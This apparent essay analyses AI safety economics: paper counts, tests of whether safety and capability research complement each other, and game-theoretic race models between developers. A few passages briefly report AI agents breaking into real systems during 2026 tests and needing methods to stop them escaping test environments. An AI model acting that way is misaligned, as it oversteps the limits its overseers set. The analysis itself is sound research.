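Most of the companies' safety papers were about alignment or testing and evaluation, and both areas grew quickly. Universities did much more of the research on ethics and bias, such as whether a model makes systematic errors about people of a particular race or income. The companies published little about agents, policy or the effects of products already in use. Even the papers on testing, from both companies and universities, mostly dealt with models before release. By a rough estimate from two language models, only 15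 to 35 percent of those papers had much to do with models in use.

Strauss and colleagues then searched all the generative AI papers for words related to eight areas of risk. The last two columns of the table show their counts divided by each group's total output (1,527 papers for the companies and 3,578 for the universities).

| Area | Company papers | University papers | Per 1,000 company papers | Per 1,000 university papers |
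|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 5.9 | 14.8 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 | 53 | 5.2 | 14.8 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| Accuracy (hallucinations, coding errors) | 24 | 28 | 15.7 | 7.8 |
| Behaviour (flattery, persuasion, addiction) | 6 | 16 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 5 | 16 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Audits and disclosure | 7 | 15 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

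Together these areas account for 4 percent of the companies' papers, which Strauss and colleagues call severe neglect. But they account for only 6 percent of the universities' papers, and neither group had a paper on addiction to chatbots or on users who form relationships with them. Universities don't sell chatbots, so commercial interest can't be the whole explanation. Another explanation is that academics who want to study these harms often lack the data, because only the companies have detailed records of how people use their products.

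Accuracy is the only large area in which companies published at a higher rate than universities, about twice as high. Accuracy problems such as hallucinations and coding errors affect nearly every paying customer. Universities published at nearly three times the companies' rate on misinformation, which mostly harms people other than the customer who generates it. We would expect this pattern if companies favoured safety research that improves their products.

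The evidence is still thin, because adding or removing a few papers would change several rows of the table. The table also probably overstates how common research on financial and medical risks is. The language model classed only 18 percent of the finance papers and 26 percent of the medical ones as safety research, and many of the others presumably just apply AI to those fields.

Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' choices partly to commercial incentives and partly to concern about existential risk, which they consider an ideology. The number of alignment papers is some evidence about the commercial returns to safety research if companies study alignment to improve their models, but it reflects researchers' beliefs if they study it because they fear a catastrophe. The size of the alignment category doesn't show which motive explains the research, because the category includes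 both making models helpful and preventing them from seeking power.

### What a count of papers leaves out

Counting papers treats a month's work by one researcher the same as a year's work by a large team with thousands of chips, and it leaves out unpublished work. Delaney and colleagues think robustness research is especially likely to stay private, because describing a defence can help attackers. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering, although companies use such safeguards widely.

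Secrecy can also distort the comparison between topics. Suppose a company runs 40 safety projects that improve its products and 40 that do not. To avoid helping competitors, it publishes only 10 of the first group, but it publishes 30 of the second. An outsider would conclude from the published work that a quarter of the company's safety research improves its products, when half does. Papers that a company publishes to improve its reputation would add to the error.

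The results also depend on who sorts the papers and how. Delaney and colleagues left out Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation between AI systems, partly because its title contained none of their search terms. That is one reason they counted no papers on multi-agent safety, even though DeepMind had worked on it. They also corrected their first version, which had missed relevant papers because of faulty code.

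The dataset Strauss and colleagues used seems to omit the InstructGPT paper, the best-known case of safety research that improved a product. The paper's citations, about 13,000, would all have counted for OpenAI and raised the company's total of 17,709 by nearly three quarters.

Other researchers define safety differently. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) sorts 6,442 papers with handmade lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. A paper that matches nine safety keywords and one ethics keyword counts as mixed rather than pure safety. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which covers 69,290 papers, limits safety to work on the misuse, misalignment or loss of control of highly capable systems. It puts truthfulness and reliability in a separate category. Under that definition, much of the research that customers value most would not count as safety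 research, so safety research would look less useful to products.

Nobody appears to have repeated either count of company papers for the period since March 2025. Both counts therefore predate the incidents and pauses of 2026, which may have changed what developers work on.

### Why doing both proves little

Even a perfect record of what companies study would not show how safety research affects their product work. A developer may do a lot of both safety and capability research because each makes the other more valuable, or because it has the money and talent for both.

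An invented example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose each kind of research adds 10 to any firm's profit and has no effect on the return to the other. An ordinary firm earns 50 before doing any research, and a firm with exceptional staff earns 30 more. The exceptional firms do both kinds of research, while ordinary firms do one or neither. An outsider would see these average profits:

| | No capability research | Capability research |
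|---|---|---|
| No safety research | 50 | 60 |
| Safety research | 60 | 100 |

Safety research appears to add 40 at firms that also do capability research and 10 at firms that do not. The whole difference of 30 comes from talent, although it makes the two kinds of research look like strong complements by the usual definition.

Athey and Stern (1998), in *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design*, analyse this problem for firms that choose several practices at once. They show that hidden differences in returns can bias several standard tests. These tests may err in the same direction, so agreement between them is little reassurance. They propose estimating a firm's output and its choice of practices together, which requires outside factors that influence the choices but are unrelated to the hidden differences.

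#### A test on Belgian manufacturers

*In Search of Complementarity in the Innovation Strategy* (Cassiman and Veugelers, 2002) reports several such tests on 269 Belgian manufacturers, examining whether a firm's own research complements technology it acquires from outside through licences, contracts, takeovers or hiring. It measures success by the share of 1992 sales that came from products the firm had introduced since 1990.

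| What the firm did | Firms | Share of sales from new products |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 16 | 14.9% |
| Own research only | 59 | 13.5% |
| Outside technology only | 16 | 9.7% |
| Both | 178 | 20.5% |

Acquiring technology was associated with a share 7.0 points higher among firms with their own research and 5.2 points lower among firms without it. This 12.2-point gap suggests that internal research and acquired technology complement each other. The gap remained statistically significant after Cassiman and Veugelers accounted for firm size, spending on innovation, exports and other characteristics. But two of the four groups had only 16 firms each, and the adjustments could not remove differences that the survey did not record.

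The two activities also tended to occur together, with a correlation of 0.18. The correlation disappeared after adjustment for other features of the firms, including how much they relied on universities and research institutes for information, so a shared cause could explain why firms did both.

A more convincing test uses a factor that directly affects only one of the two activities. A firm that can protect its inventions through secrecy or a head start gains more from doing its own research, but this protection should not by itself make buying a licence or another company more attractive. If well-protected firms also acquire more technology, their own research has probably made outside technology more valuable to them. Cassiman and Veugelers found that well-protected firms did more of both, although protection had a smaller effect on acquiring technology than on doing research.

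Their most demanding test did not confirm that the two activities are complements. To remove the influence of hidden differences between firms, they replaced each firm's actual choices with the choices predicted from its recorded characteristics. These predictions were right only 56 to 61 percent of the time, which may be why the result became unclear. The published version of the study, *In Search of Complementarity in Innovation Strategy* (Cassiman and Veugelers, 2006), concludes that the two activities are complements, but that how strongly they complement each other depends on the rest of the firm's strategy.

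### A workable test for AI developers

Data from 269 firms could not settle the question for Belgian manufacturing, so comparing a handful of frontier developers is unlikely to settle it for AI. A better approach would be to find or create something that changes the cost of safety research without directly affecting capability research or products.

Few events affect a company's safety research without also directly affecting its product work. Cheaper chips and better AI agents help both kinds of research. A law that prevents a company from selling an untested model changes the value of both the product and the test. Anthropic changed both activities at once when it moved engineers to safety work while postponing pretraining.

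Economists have found suitable events elsewhere. In *Estimating Management Practice Complementarity Between Decentralization and Performance Pay*, Hong, Kueng and Yang use differences in how steeply income tax rises with income across Canadian regions. A steeper tax takes more of an employee's bonus, which makes performance pay less attractive. The tax has no obvious direct effect on how a firm distributes authority, so regional differences in authority could result from the differences in pay.

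#### Chips by lottery

A foundation could use a lottery to give some AI developers chips that they may use only for safety research. If capability research then grew faster at the winners than at the losers, safety and capability research would be behaving as complements in practice. If it grew more slowly, the reason might be lower returns to capability research or a shortage of staff, as in the earlier example of the firm with one team. The researchers would need to know which resources were scarce before drawing a conclusion about returns.

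A developer might also accept the donated chips and move some of its safety teams' existing chips to capability research. Safety and capability research would then seem to rise together, even if the safety research had not helped the capability research.

#### An experiment inside one company

A large developer could avoid the shortage of companies by running the experiment on its own product teams. It would assign teams at random to four groups, which would receive extra safety researchers, extra capability researchers, both or neither. Suppose the teams' average profits six months later, on a scale where 100 is the average with no extra help, were as follows:

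| | No extra capability researchers | Extra capability researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No extra safety researchers | 100 | 110 |
| Extra safety researchers | 104 | 118 |

Extra safety researchers add 8 to profit when a team also receives extra capability researchers, and 4 when it doesn't. The difference of 4 is the estimate of complementarity. Teams were assigned extra researchers at random, so differences in talent cannot explain it on average.

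Chance can also hide a gap of this size. If profits within each group have a standard deviation of 20, and each group has n teams, the standard error of the estimated gap is

√(4 × 20²/n) = 40/√n

With 25 teams in each group, the standard error is 8, twice the gap. To bring it down to 2, the company would need 400 teams in each group, or 1,600 in total. It would need only 100 teams in total if it instead measured the change in each team's profit since before the experiment, and those changes had a standard deviation of 5.

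Some teams might ignore the extra staff, and the teams that used them would benefit to different degrees. Kim shows that, in that case, a common way of analysing the data can give a biased estimate of how two treatments interact. The company would therefore have to record how much help each team used and choose its method of analysis with this problem in mind.

This design suits research on safeguards or on testing agents, which one team can use without the others. It does not suit research on interpretability or deception, because those results reach every team through the shared model. For that research, each new flagship model is effectively one observation, and a developer produces only a few a year.

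Anthropic makes capability researchers wait 14 days before they may use a new frontier model. The wait makes capability research harder at a known date without restricting safety research. Records from those weeks could show whether safety teams gain chips and staff while capability researchers cannot use the new model. Two weeks is probably too short to learn much about returns.

#### The records a study would need

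| Record | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Computing used by each project, month by month | To tell whether outside help adds to safety research or replaces what the company would have spent |
| Staff hours on each project | To include research that depends more on people than on chips |
| Planned and actual release dates | To measure delays |
| Safety test results and the decisions that followed | To separate delays due to safety from ordinary lateness |
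| Revenue and running costs of each product | To measure the payoff |
| The date and amount of any outside help | To identify the change in cost |

The planned release dates and each project's label as safety or product work must both come from before the work began. Otherwise, a company can quietly revise its plan and appear to be on time. If managers reclassify safety projects as product work once they prove useful, safety research will appear never to help products.

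Projects that serve both purposes need their own label, which Anthropic's published figures do not include. Without it, the study could not measure the overlap. Two people should label the projects independently and report how often they disagree.

No one seems to have published such a test on AI developers. Neither count of papers is such a test, and the economic models of Gan and Tsoy assume how safety work affects a company instead of estimating it from company records. Outsiders have occasional staff totals, one week's figure for the share of research computing used for safety, and the dates products went on sale. For now, only a developer or an outside evaluator with the kind of access Anthropic gave METR could run the test.

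## How rivals change the choice between safety and speed

A safety measure that takes time changes a company's position relative to its rivals, but an experiment inside one company would treat the rivals' plans as fixed. Suppose a four-week safety project costs a developer $10 million in lost sales and prevents accidents that would have cost it $15 million on average. A developer without rivals gains $5 million and does the project. If a competitor is about to release a similar model, the developer also loses customers worth $20 million to that competitor during the delay, for a net loss of $15 million.

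The developer would still rather hurry if its competitor waited, because waiting would bring it $5 million, while releasing at once would win it the competitor's customers, worth $20 million. Both companies therefore hurry, although each would be $5 million better off if both waited. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, treat this kind of situation as a collective action problem and argue that competitive pressure could lead AI companies to invest too little in safety.

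### When one firm's caution encourages another's

The choice is different if a hasty release by either company can hurt both, perhaps because an accident would lead to strict regulation of the whole industry. The table gives one company's profit in an invented example of this.

| | Rival hurries | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Firm hurries | 40 | 70 |
| Firm waits | 30 | 80 |

Waiting lowers the firm's payoff by 10 if its rival hurries and raises it by 10 if its rival waits. Economists call the two firms' caution strategic complements, because more caution at one firm raises the return to caution at the other. Complements inside a firm are defined the same way, except that here the second activity is a rival's choice. In the four-week example, waiting costs a company $15 million whatever its rival does, so one company's caution doesn't encourage the other's.

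When the firms' choices are strategic complements, they can end up in either of two equilibria, where neither firm gains by changing its choice alone. If both wait, each earns 80 and has no reason to hurry. If both hurry, each earns 40, but a firm that slowed down alone would get only 30. The firms therefore need assurance that the other will wait more than they need a penalty for hurrying.

Complements inside a firm and strategic complements between firms can occur separately. A developer whose safety team only takes chips away from product work may still become more careful when its rival does. Conversely, a rival's early release may lead a developer to launch before its safeguards are ready, even if those safeguards would make its strong model worth more.

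At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so", and Amodei agreed but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes both men as a sign that each firm would slow down if its rivals did. Their statements fit the four-week example as well as they fit the table, because both companies in that example would also prefer a pause that bound everyone. We can't tell from them whether either man's company would keep to an unenforced pause.

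### The original race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team i has a capability cᵢ, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety sᵢ between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of cᵢ − sᵢ wins. A disaster then follows with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's level of safety.

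A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 it does not mind who wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which reuses this set-up, suggests that firms may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster if coming first brings only a modest advantage, or if a disaster would damage an economy they all care about.

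Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − Δ, which is worth about s − Δ to the second team. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). It stays behind only if

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader therefore takes a share of the possible precautions s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the level of enmity, or takes all of them if Δ/e is more than 1. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, it takes only 20 percent of the possible precautions, and a disaster is 80 percent likely. Halving enmity doubles its precautions to 40 percent.

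Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because the top two are likely to be closer together. With n teams, the average gap between the top two is μ/(n + 1). If μ and e are both 1, average safety is 33 percent with two teams and 17 percent with five. Wider differences in skill make the race safer because the leader more often has enough of a lead to be careful. If capabilities range up to 2 instead of 1, average safety with two teams rises to 58 percent.

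*Racing to the Precipice* also reports that danger rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer than private knowledge does, unless a small advantage almost guarantees victory.

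In the original model, each team chooses its precautions once and competes for a single prize. Those assumptions suit a race in which the first company to build some system gains lasting dominance. They suit the present market less well, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell models at the same time and can change their plans in response to each other.

### More firms and more resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how the number of firms affects the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. In the paper, each firm divides a fixed stock of resources between speed and safety. Speed improves the firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety lowers the risk that its system causes a catastrophe.

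In *Existential Risk and the AGI Race*, an earlier version of the work, Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita (2026) describe a race in which the time each firm needs to finish is partly random. The chance of catastrophe depends on how the winner divided its resources between speed and safety. A catastrophe imposes a large loss on every firm, and if none occurs, the winner takes a prize.

When a firm has more rivals, it has less influence on who wins, and so less reason to hurry. But it also has less reason to be careful, because its own haste causes a catastrophe only if it wins. With ten equal firms, each wins one time in ten, compared with one time in two when there are only two firms. In the finished paper, dividing the same total resources among more firms shifts them towards speed, which brings AGI sooner and makes a catastrophe more likely when it comes.

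With enough firms in the market, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Invented figures show how this can be rational. Suppose the prize is worth 100, a catastrophe costs every firm 200, and any winner has a 40 percent chance of causing one. Winning is worth

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20

A firm that loses the race, or never enters it, still suffers the catastrophe if one happens, so its expected payoff is −80. A firm that wins also expects a loss, but a smaller one.

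A believable promise of caution can slow a rival. Using the same figures, suppose one firm's chance of causing a catastrophe falls from 40 to 10 percent. A rival that loses to it is then worse off by 20 instead of 80, so a rival that would run a 40 percent risk gains nothing by beating it. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, the paper finds that when a firm convincingly commits to safer, slower development, this leads its competitors to slow down too. One firm's caution then encourages caution in the others, making their choices strategic complements, although speed and safety compete for resources inside each firm.

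The commitment has to be hard to reverse. Anthropic's promise to pause training evidently was not hard enough to reverse, because the company later withdrew it. A government-backed project designed to put safety first could be more convincing, and UChicago Harris reports that the model supports one for this reason.

In this model, giving every firm more money or chips always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on danger depends on the number of firms. With few firms, the extra resources can make the outcome safer, because each firm still values AGI enough to protect it. Above the number of firms at which AGI becomes a bad bet, the effect reverses. This complicates the argument that a developer needs product revenue to pay for safety research, since the same revenue could make a crowded industry more dangerous.

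Even the effect of adding firms depends on the model. In an earlier analysis of competition to develop a dangerous technology, Polborn (2025), who also worked on the AGI paper, found that additional players make everyone less reckless. In that model, all players choose the same level of activity in equilibrium, and the danger comes from having at least two competitors. A regulator deciding whether to merge or split up AI companies for safety would need to know which model fits better, and neither is based on data from AI companies.

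### The price of chips

Governments can affect developers' resources through taxes, subsidies and export controls on chips. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) ask whether more expensive compute would make a race safer. In their model, each firm decides how much compute to buy and divides it between performance and safety. A firm's chance of winning equals its share of the firms' total performance. A disaster harms every firm, and the winner gets a prize only if no disaster occurs.

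Let Xₚ be a firm's compute for performance and Xₛ its compute for safety. The model assumes that

p = B·Xₚᵇ

s = A·Xₛᵃ / p^θ

Here, p is performance and s is the odds that the firm does not cause a disaster, so s = 4 means odds of four to one, or an 80 percent chance of not causing one. The exponents a and b measure how well safety and performance respond to compute, and A and B are constants. θ measures how much harder it is to make a stronger system safe. It can be negative, which means that better performance makes a system easier to make safe.

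For identical firms, a higher chip price makes the outcome safer only if θ > a/b. Suppose cheaper chips lead a firm to double both kinds of compute, which multiplies s by 2^(a − θb). If a and b are both ½ and θ is 1.5, the odds of avoiding disaster fall from 4 to about 3.4, which lowers the probability from 80 to 77 percent. If θ is only 0.5, the same doubling raises the probability to about 83 percent. Expensive chips therefore improve safety when performance outpaces it, and reduce safety when the two grow easily together.

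Nobody has measured θ for frontier models, and the mixed relation between capability and safety scores is not enough to infer it. A government that raised the price of chips to make AI safer would not know whether the policy would work, because that depends on θ.

Subsidizing a single firm can backfire if the subsidy is too small. A modest subsidy may help the firm catch up with its rival and lead both to cut corners on safety, whereas a very large one lets it win while spending heavily on safety. As the subsidy grows, the chance of disaster approaches zero. This assumes the prize is fixed, because a firm that could earn more by going further might not use its advantage to improve safety.

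Jensen and colleagues find that when a government supports the firm that takes safety most seriously, a disaster usually becomes less likely if that firm thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rivals do. If the difference in beliefs is small, this support often makes a disaster more likely, because its main effect is to intensify the race.

### Releasing early, or letting a rival go first

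A developer that has finished a model must still choose when to release it. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two firms that can each release a product now or test it for one period and then decide whether to release it. The product may be unsafe, and the firm pays for only part of the resulting harm. An early release reveals whether the product is safe, while testing gives a less certain answer. The firm that releases first keeps a larger share of the market.

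This example uses invented figures and is simpler than the paper's model. Two firms each have a product with a 20 percent chance of a serious fault, and either both products have the fault or neither does. A firm that releases a faulty product early loses 100. A safe product earns 20 in the first period. In the second period, it earns each firm 20 if both released at the same time. Otherwise, it earns the early firm 30 and the late firm 10. A firm that waits can test its product and is certain to find any fault.

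Releasing in the first period loses a firm 4 on average, since 80% × 20 − 20% × 100 = −4. Adding the second period gives these expected profits for one firm:

| | Rival releases early | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Firm releases early | 12 | 20 |
| Firm waits | 8 | 16 |

Each firm earns 4 more by releasing early, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release untested products and earn 12 each, though each would have earned 16 if both had waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. It becomes more likely as the advantage of going first grows. It is also more likely when the firms' products tend to share faults, because a head start takes customers from a rival only if the rival's product also turns out to be safe.

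Competition can also cause delay. Suppose going first brings no advantage, testing provides no information, and a fault costs 180 instead of 100. A firm that releases early loses 20 in the first period and expects to earn 16 in the second, for a total of −4. Its rival can wait and release only if the product proves safe, which is worth 16. Each firm prefers to wait for the other, so neither releases, even though the pair would gain 12 if one of them did.

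In the full model, firms release too early when the risk that a product is unsafe is low. At moderate risk, too few release early, because each hopes to learn from the other. At high risk, neither firm releases early, and joint owners of both firms would make the same choice. Better tests do not always help, because when testing is more informative than watching a rival, one firm's early release gives the other more reason to follow. Both may then release early only because each fears being left behind.

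A delay that firms consider too long may suit everyone else. Choi and colleagues find that when an unsafe product could do great harm to the public, it is usually best for neither firm to release in the first period. Their proposed remedies include liability rules that balance the harm a firm does to others against the benefits it brings them, and direct regulation where the race persists.

The assumption about shared faults seems realistic, since agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real systems during tests in 2026. The assumption that a firm can prevent any further harm by withdrawing an unsafe product fits less well, because nobody can recall an AI model's weights after a thief has copied them, or undo a catastrophe. When harm is irreversible, learning from a rival's early release is much less useful.

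### When two firms slow down together

In the models so far, firms make only one or two decisions, but real developers can speed up or slow down every month and watch how others react. In September, Amodei called for companies to pace frontier AI development. Fudenberg and Koh then wrote their second paper on AI races, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), which examines when two firms that care only about profit would do this without government involvement.

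Each firm chooses a development speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and public preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once the leading firm passes it, there is a hazard, which is the probability per unit of time of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. A catastrophe permanently ends both firms' profits.

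Before that, firm i earns e^(αAᵢ − βAⱼ) per unit of time, where Aᵢ is its own capability and Aⱼ its rival's. Its profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at the lower rate β. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows at rate α − β. If both keep pace with the safety threshold, it grows at g(α − β). Profit growth is (1 − g)(α − β) higher when both race, so both firms prefer to keep pace when the hazard exceeds that difference.

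A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up more, (1 − g)α, because it loses its own growth without reducing its rival's. Between these two values, both firms would be better off if they both slowed down, but neither wants to slow down alone. The outcome then depends on what each expects the other to do, as in the earlier table with profits of 40 and 80.

Suppose α is 2, β is 1, and the hazard is 0.3 at any point above the threshold.

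| Speed of safety progress (g) | Both firms prefer to keep pace if the hazard exceeds | Worth slowing down alone if the hazard exceeds | Outcome at a hazard of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Both race |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Both race or both keep pace |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Both can keep pace, and a permanent race is no longer stable |

When safety progresses faster, firms that keep pace with the threshold give up less growth, which favours restraint. Racing also becomes less risky, because racing firms stay closer to the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, under their assumptions about the hazard, the effect favouring restraint is at least as large.

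But even fast safety progress would not always end the race. If the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with the distance above the threshold, racing firms face only a slight hazard when safety progress is fast. With α at 2, β at 1 and a discount rate of 3, a permanent race remains an equilibrium at every speed of safety progress if each unit of distance adds less than 4 to the hazard. The firms may still keep pace in that case, but only if they trust each other to do so.

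A leader that wants both firms to slow down may have to give up its lead. In the equilibrium where they do slow down, the leader waits for its rival to catch up, and then they advance together. If the rival intends to race regardless, the leader gives up its lead for nothing. In one numerical example in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a leader that slows down until such a rival catches up earns 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start. The leader also keeps racing if safety is already too far behind, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long.

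Restraint is harder when firms can keep new capabilities secret until release, because a firm can build a lead before its rival finds out. At intermediate levels of danger, the firms can therefore keep pace only if they release models to the public soon enough.

*Racing to Ruin*, the first of the two papers, treats trust between firms as the main difficulty. In its model, a firm that stops developing can never restart. A firm should stop when continuing would add less to its profit than to the danger, for instance when another month would raise profit by 2 percent but bring a 3 percent chance of disaster. If each firm can see immediately whether the other has stopped, neither goes beyond that point. But if each thinks it fairly likely that the other will never stop, both continue until a disaster happens. Faster detection does not always help, because a firm that can quickly see its rival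 stop may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first.

Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, is more pessimistic that the threat of a shared catastrophe will deter rivals from racing. If both sides would suffer equally no matter who caused it, the harm is the same whether a side comes first or second, so only the prize affects its choice. This reasoning holds when slowing down changes only who gets there first. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, however, a firm that slows down can also lower the risk of catastrophe, because its rival may slow down in response.

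Both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers leave out harm to people outside the two firms, so a pace that satisfies the firms could still be too fast for everyone else. The safety threshold also rises at the same speed however much the firms spend on safety research, so the model can show how safety progress would change a race but not whether racing firms would fund it.

### How the models differ

| Model | Does competition reduce safety? | What changes the answer |
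|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Yes, more teams leave the winner a smaller lead | A leader far ahead, or teams that do not mind losing to each other |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Yes, more firms move resources from safety to speed | A believable commitment to caution by one firm |
| Jensen and colleagues | Often, when firms are evenly matched | A very large advantage for one firm, or performance that makes safety easier |
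| Choi and colleagues | Sometimes, through early release | A small head start or a high chance of a fault, which makes firms wait |
| *Racing to Ruin* | Usually, firms go further than a single firm would | Quick detection of a rival's decision, combined with trust |
| *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Yes, when the danger is low | High danger or fast safety progress, which makes restraint possible |

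Much of the disagreement between models comes from whether they let a firm respond to its rival. If each firm chooses only once, a cautious firm falls behind. If firms can watch each other and react, caution may spread, but haste may spread just as easily. The announcements and pauses of 2026 suggest that AI companies watch each other, so the models that let firms react are probably more realistic. However, those models include only two firms, and an agreement that works between two may fail among five.

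In all six models, safety slows a developer down, uses resources or reduces early sales. None of them includes safety research that improves the product, such as RLHF. Pressure to beat rivals would encourage a developer to do that kind of research sooner, but discourage it from spending an extra month on testing. Competition therefore affects which safety research a company does, as well as how much.

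### An experiment with an artificial race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them, who played in pairs as companies competing for technological supremacy. In each round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half.

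Choosing Unsafe also paid more in every round. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If the players chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The player with the most steps at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds.

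Only a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the player's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

The middle columns of the table, calculated from these rules, show what a player could expect from making the same choice in all nine rounds. The last column shows the actual share of Unsafe choices from the second round onwards.

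| Maximum risk | Against a rival who is always Safe | Against a rival who is always Unsafe | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Safe 59, Unsafe 109 | Safe 5, Unsafe 61 | 64.0% |
| 60% | Safe 59, Unsafe 49 | Safe 5, Unsafe 27 | 55.8% |
| 90% | Safe 59, Unsafe 12 | Safe 5, Unsafe 7 | 56.4% |

At 10 percent, Unsafe is the better fixed choice against either rival. At 60 and 90 percent, the better fixed choice is the one that matches the rival's, so a player has more reason to be cautious when its rival is cautious too. Players could do even better by changing their choices between rounds, but the table shows why they might watch each other closely.

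Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90 percent than at 60 percent. Instead, people chose it 0.6 percentage points more often at 90 percent, a difference of about 0.03 standard deviations. The other main prediction, that people's general willingness to take risks would affect their choices, also failed.

The researchers added the 10 percent group later. Its members chose Unsafe about 8 points more often than the others, a difference of roughly a third of a standard deviation that was barely statistically significant. (One caption in the paper gives the direction of this difference the wrong way round, but the averages are clear.)

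The rival's previous move was a better predictor. After a rival's Unsafe move, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the other factors in the analysis. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it 65 to 70 percent of the time. In a different analysis that accounted for each pair's general tendency to choose Unsafe, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and chance could more easily explain the result. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks anyway.

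The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often than players who were behind, but this difference was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. When a player had just played Unsafe and the rival had played Safe, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so a new experiment is needed to confirm them.

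The experiment cannot show that competition makes people less careful, because every participant had a competitor. Testing that would have required a comparison group whose members developed the technology alone or earned the same prize whether or not they came first. The experiment also left out the danger that matters most in the race models, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk.

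Unlike an online player with a few pounds at stake, a company has lawyers, a board, a reputation and months to decide, and it rarely learns exactly how careful its rivals have been. Some of these differences should make it less likely to copy a rival's haste. But a company that falls behind may lose investors and staff as well as a prize, which could make copying more likely. The experiment gives some reason to think that people respond more to a rival's last move than to the size of a risk, though no estimate of how strongly an AI company would.

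## What happens when safety results are shared

The players in the race experiment could only watch each other's moves. AI developers can also publish what they have learned, and this may make a rival safer, faster or both, depending on what they disclose.

### Four kinds of disclosure

Suppose a developer releases a model today, and its rival will finish training an equally capable one in 6 months. The rival's release threshold requires a better way to stop agents from breaking out of test environments, which would take it 12 months and $50 million to develop alone. If the first developer publishes its method, the rival can adopt it in 2 months for $5 million and release in month 6 instead of month 12, which halves the first developer's head start.

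If the rival's model needed 14 months of training, publishing the method would save the rival money but not change its release date. A rival without a release threshold would sell its model in month 6 either way, so publication could only make that model safer. The leader therefore gives up the most when it shares a method with a rival that takes safety seriously.

| What the developer discloses | Its own lead | Rival's cost | Rival's release date |
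|---|---|---|---|
| A safety method | Shrinks if safety was delaying the rival | Falls | Earlier if safety was delaying it |
| A discovered danger | Grows if the rival stops to deal with the danger | Lower for finding the fault, higher if it must now repair it | Usually later, unless the warning prevents a failed training run |
| A capability finding | Shrinks | Falls | Earlier |
| The share of compute spent on safety | No direct effect | No direct effect | Depends on how the rival reacts |

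A safety warning can also reveal how capable a model is. OpenAI's August warning about Astra's hacking ability showed other developers what to test for, but also how strong OpenAI's next model was. The race models differ on whether such knowledge makes a race more dangerous.

A rival can't copy anything from a figure for safety compute, such as Anthropic's 6 percent. But a rival that spends less might feel pressure to catch up, and one that spends more might decide it can cut back. If auditors checked the figures, developers could use them to enforce an agreement on minimum safety spending.

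### Risk compensation

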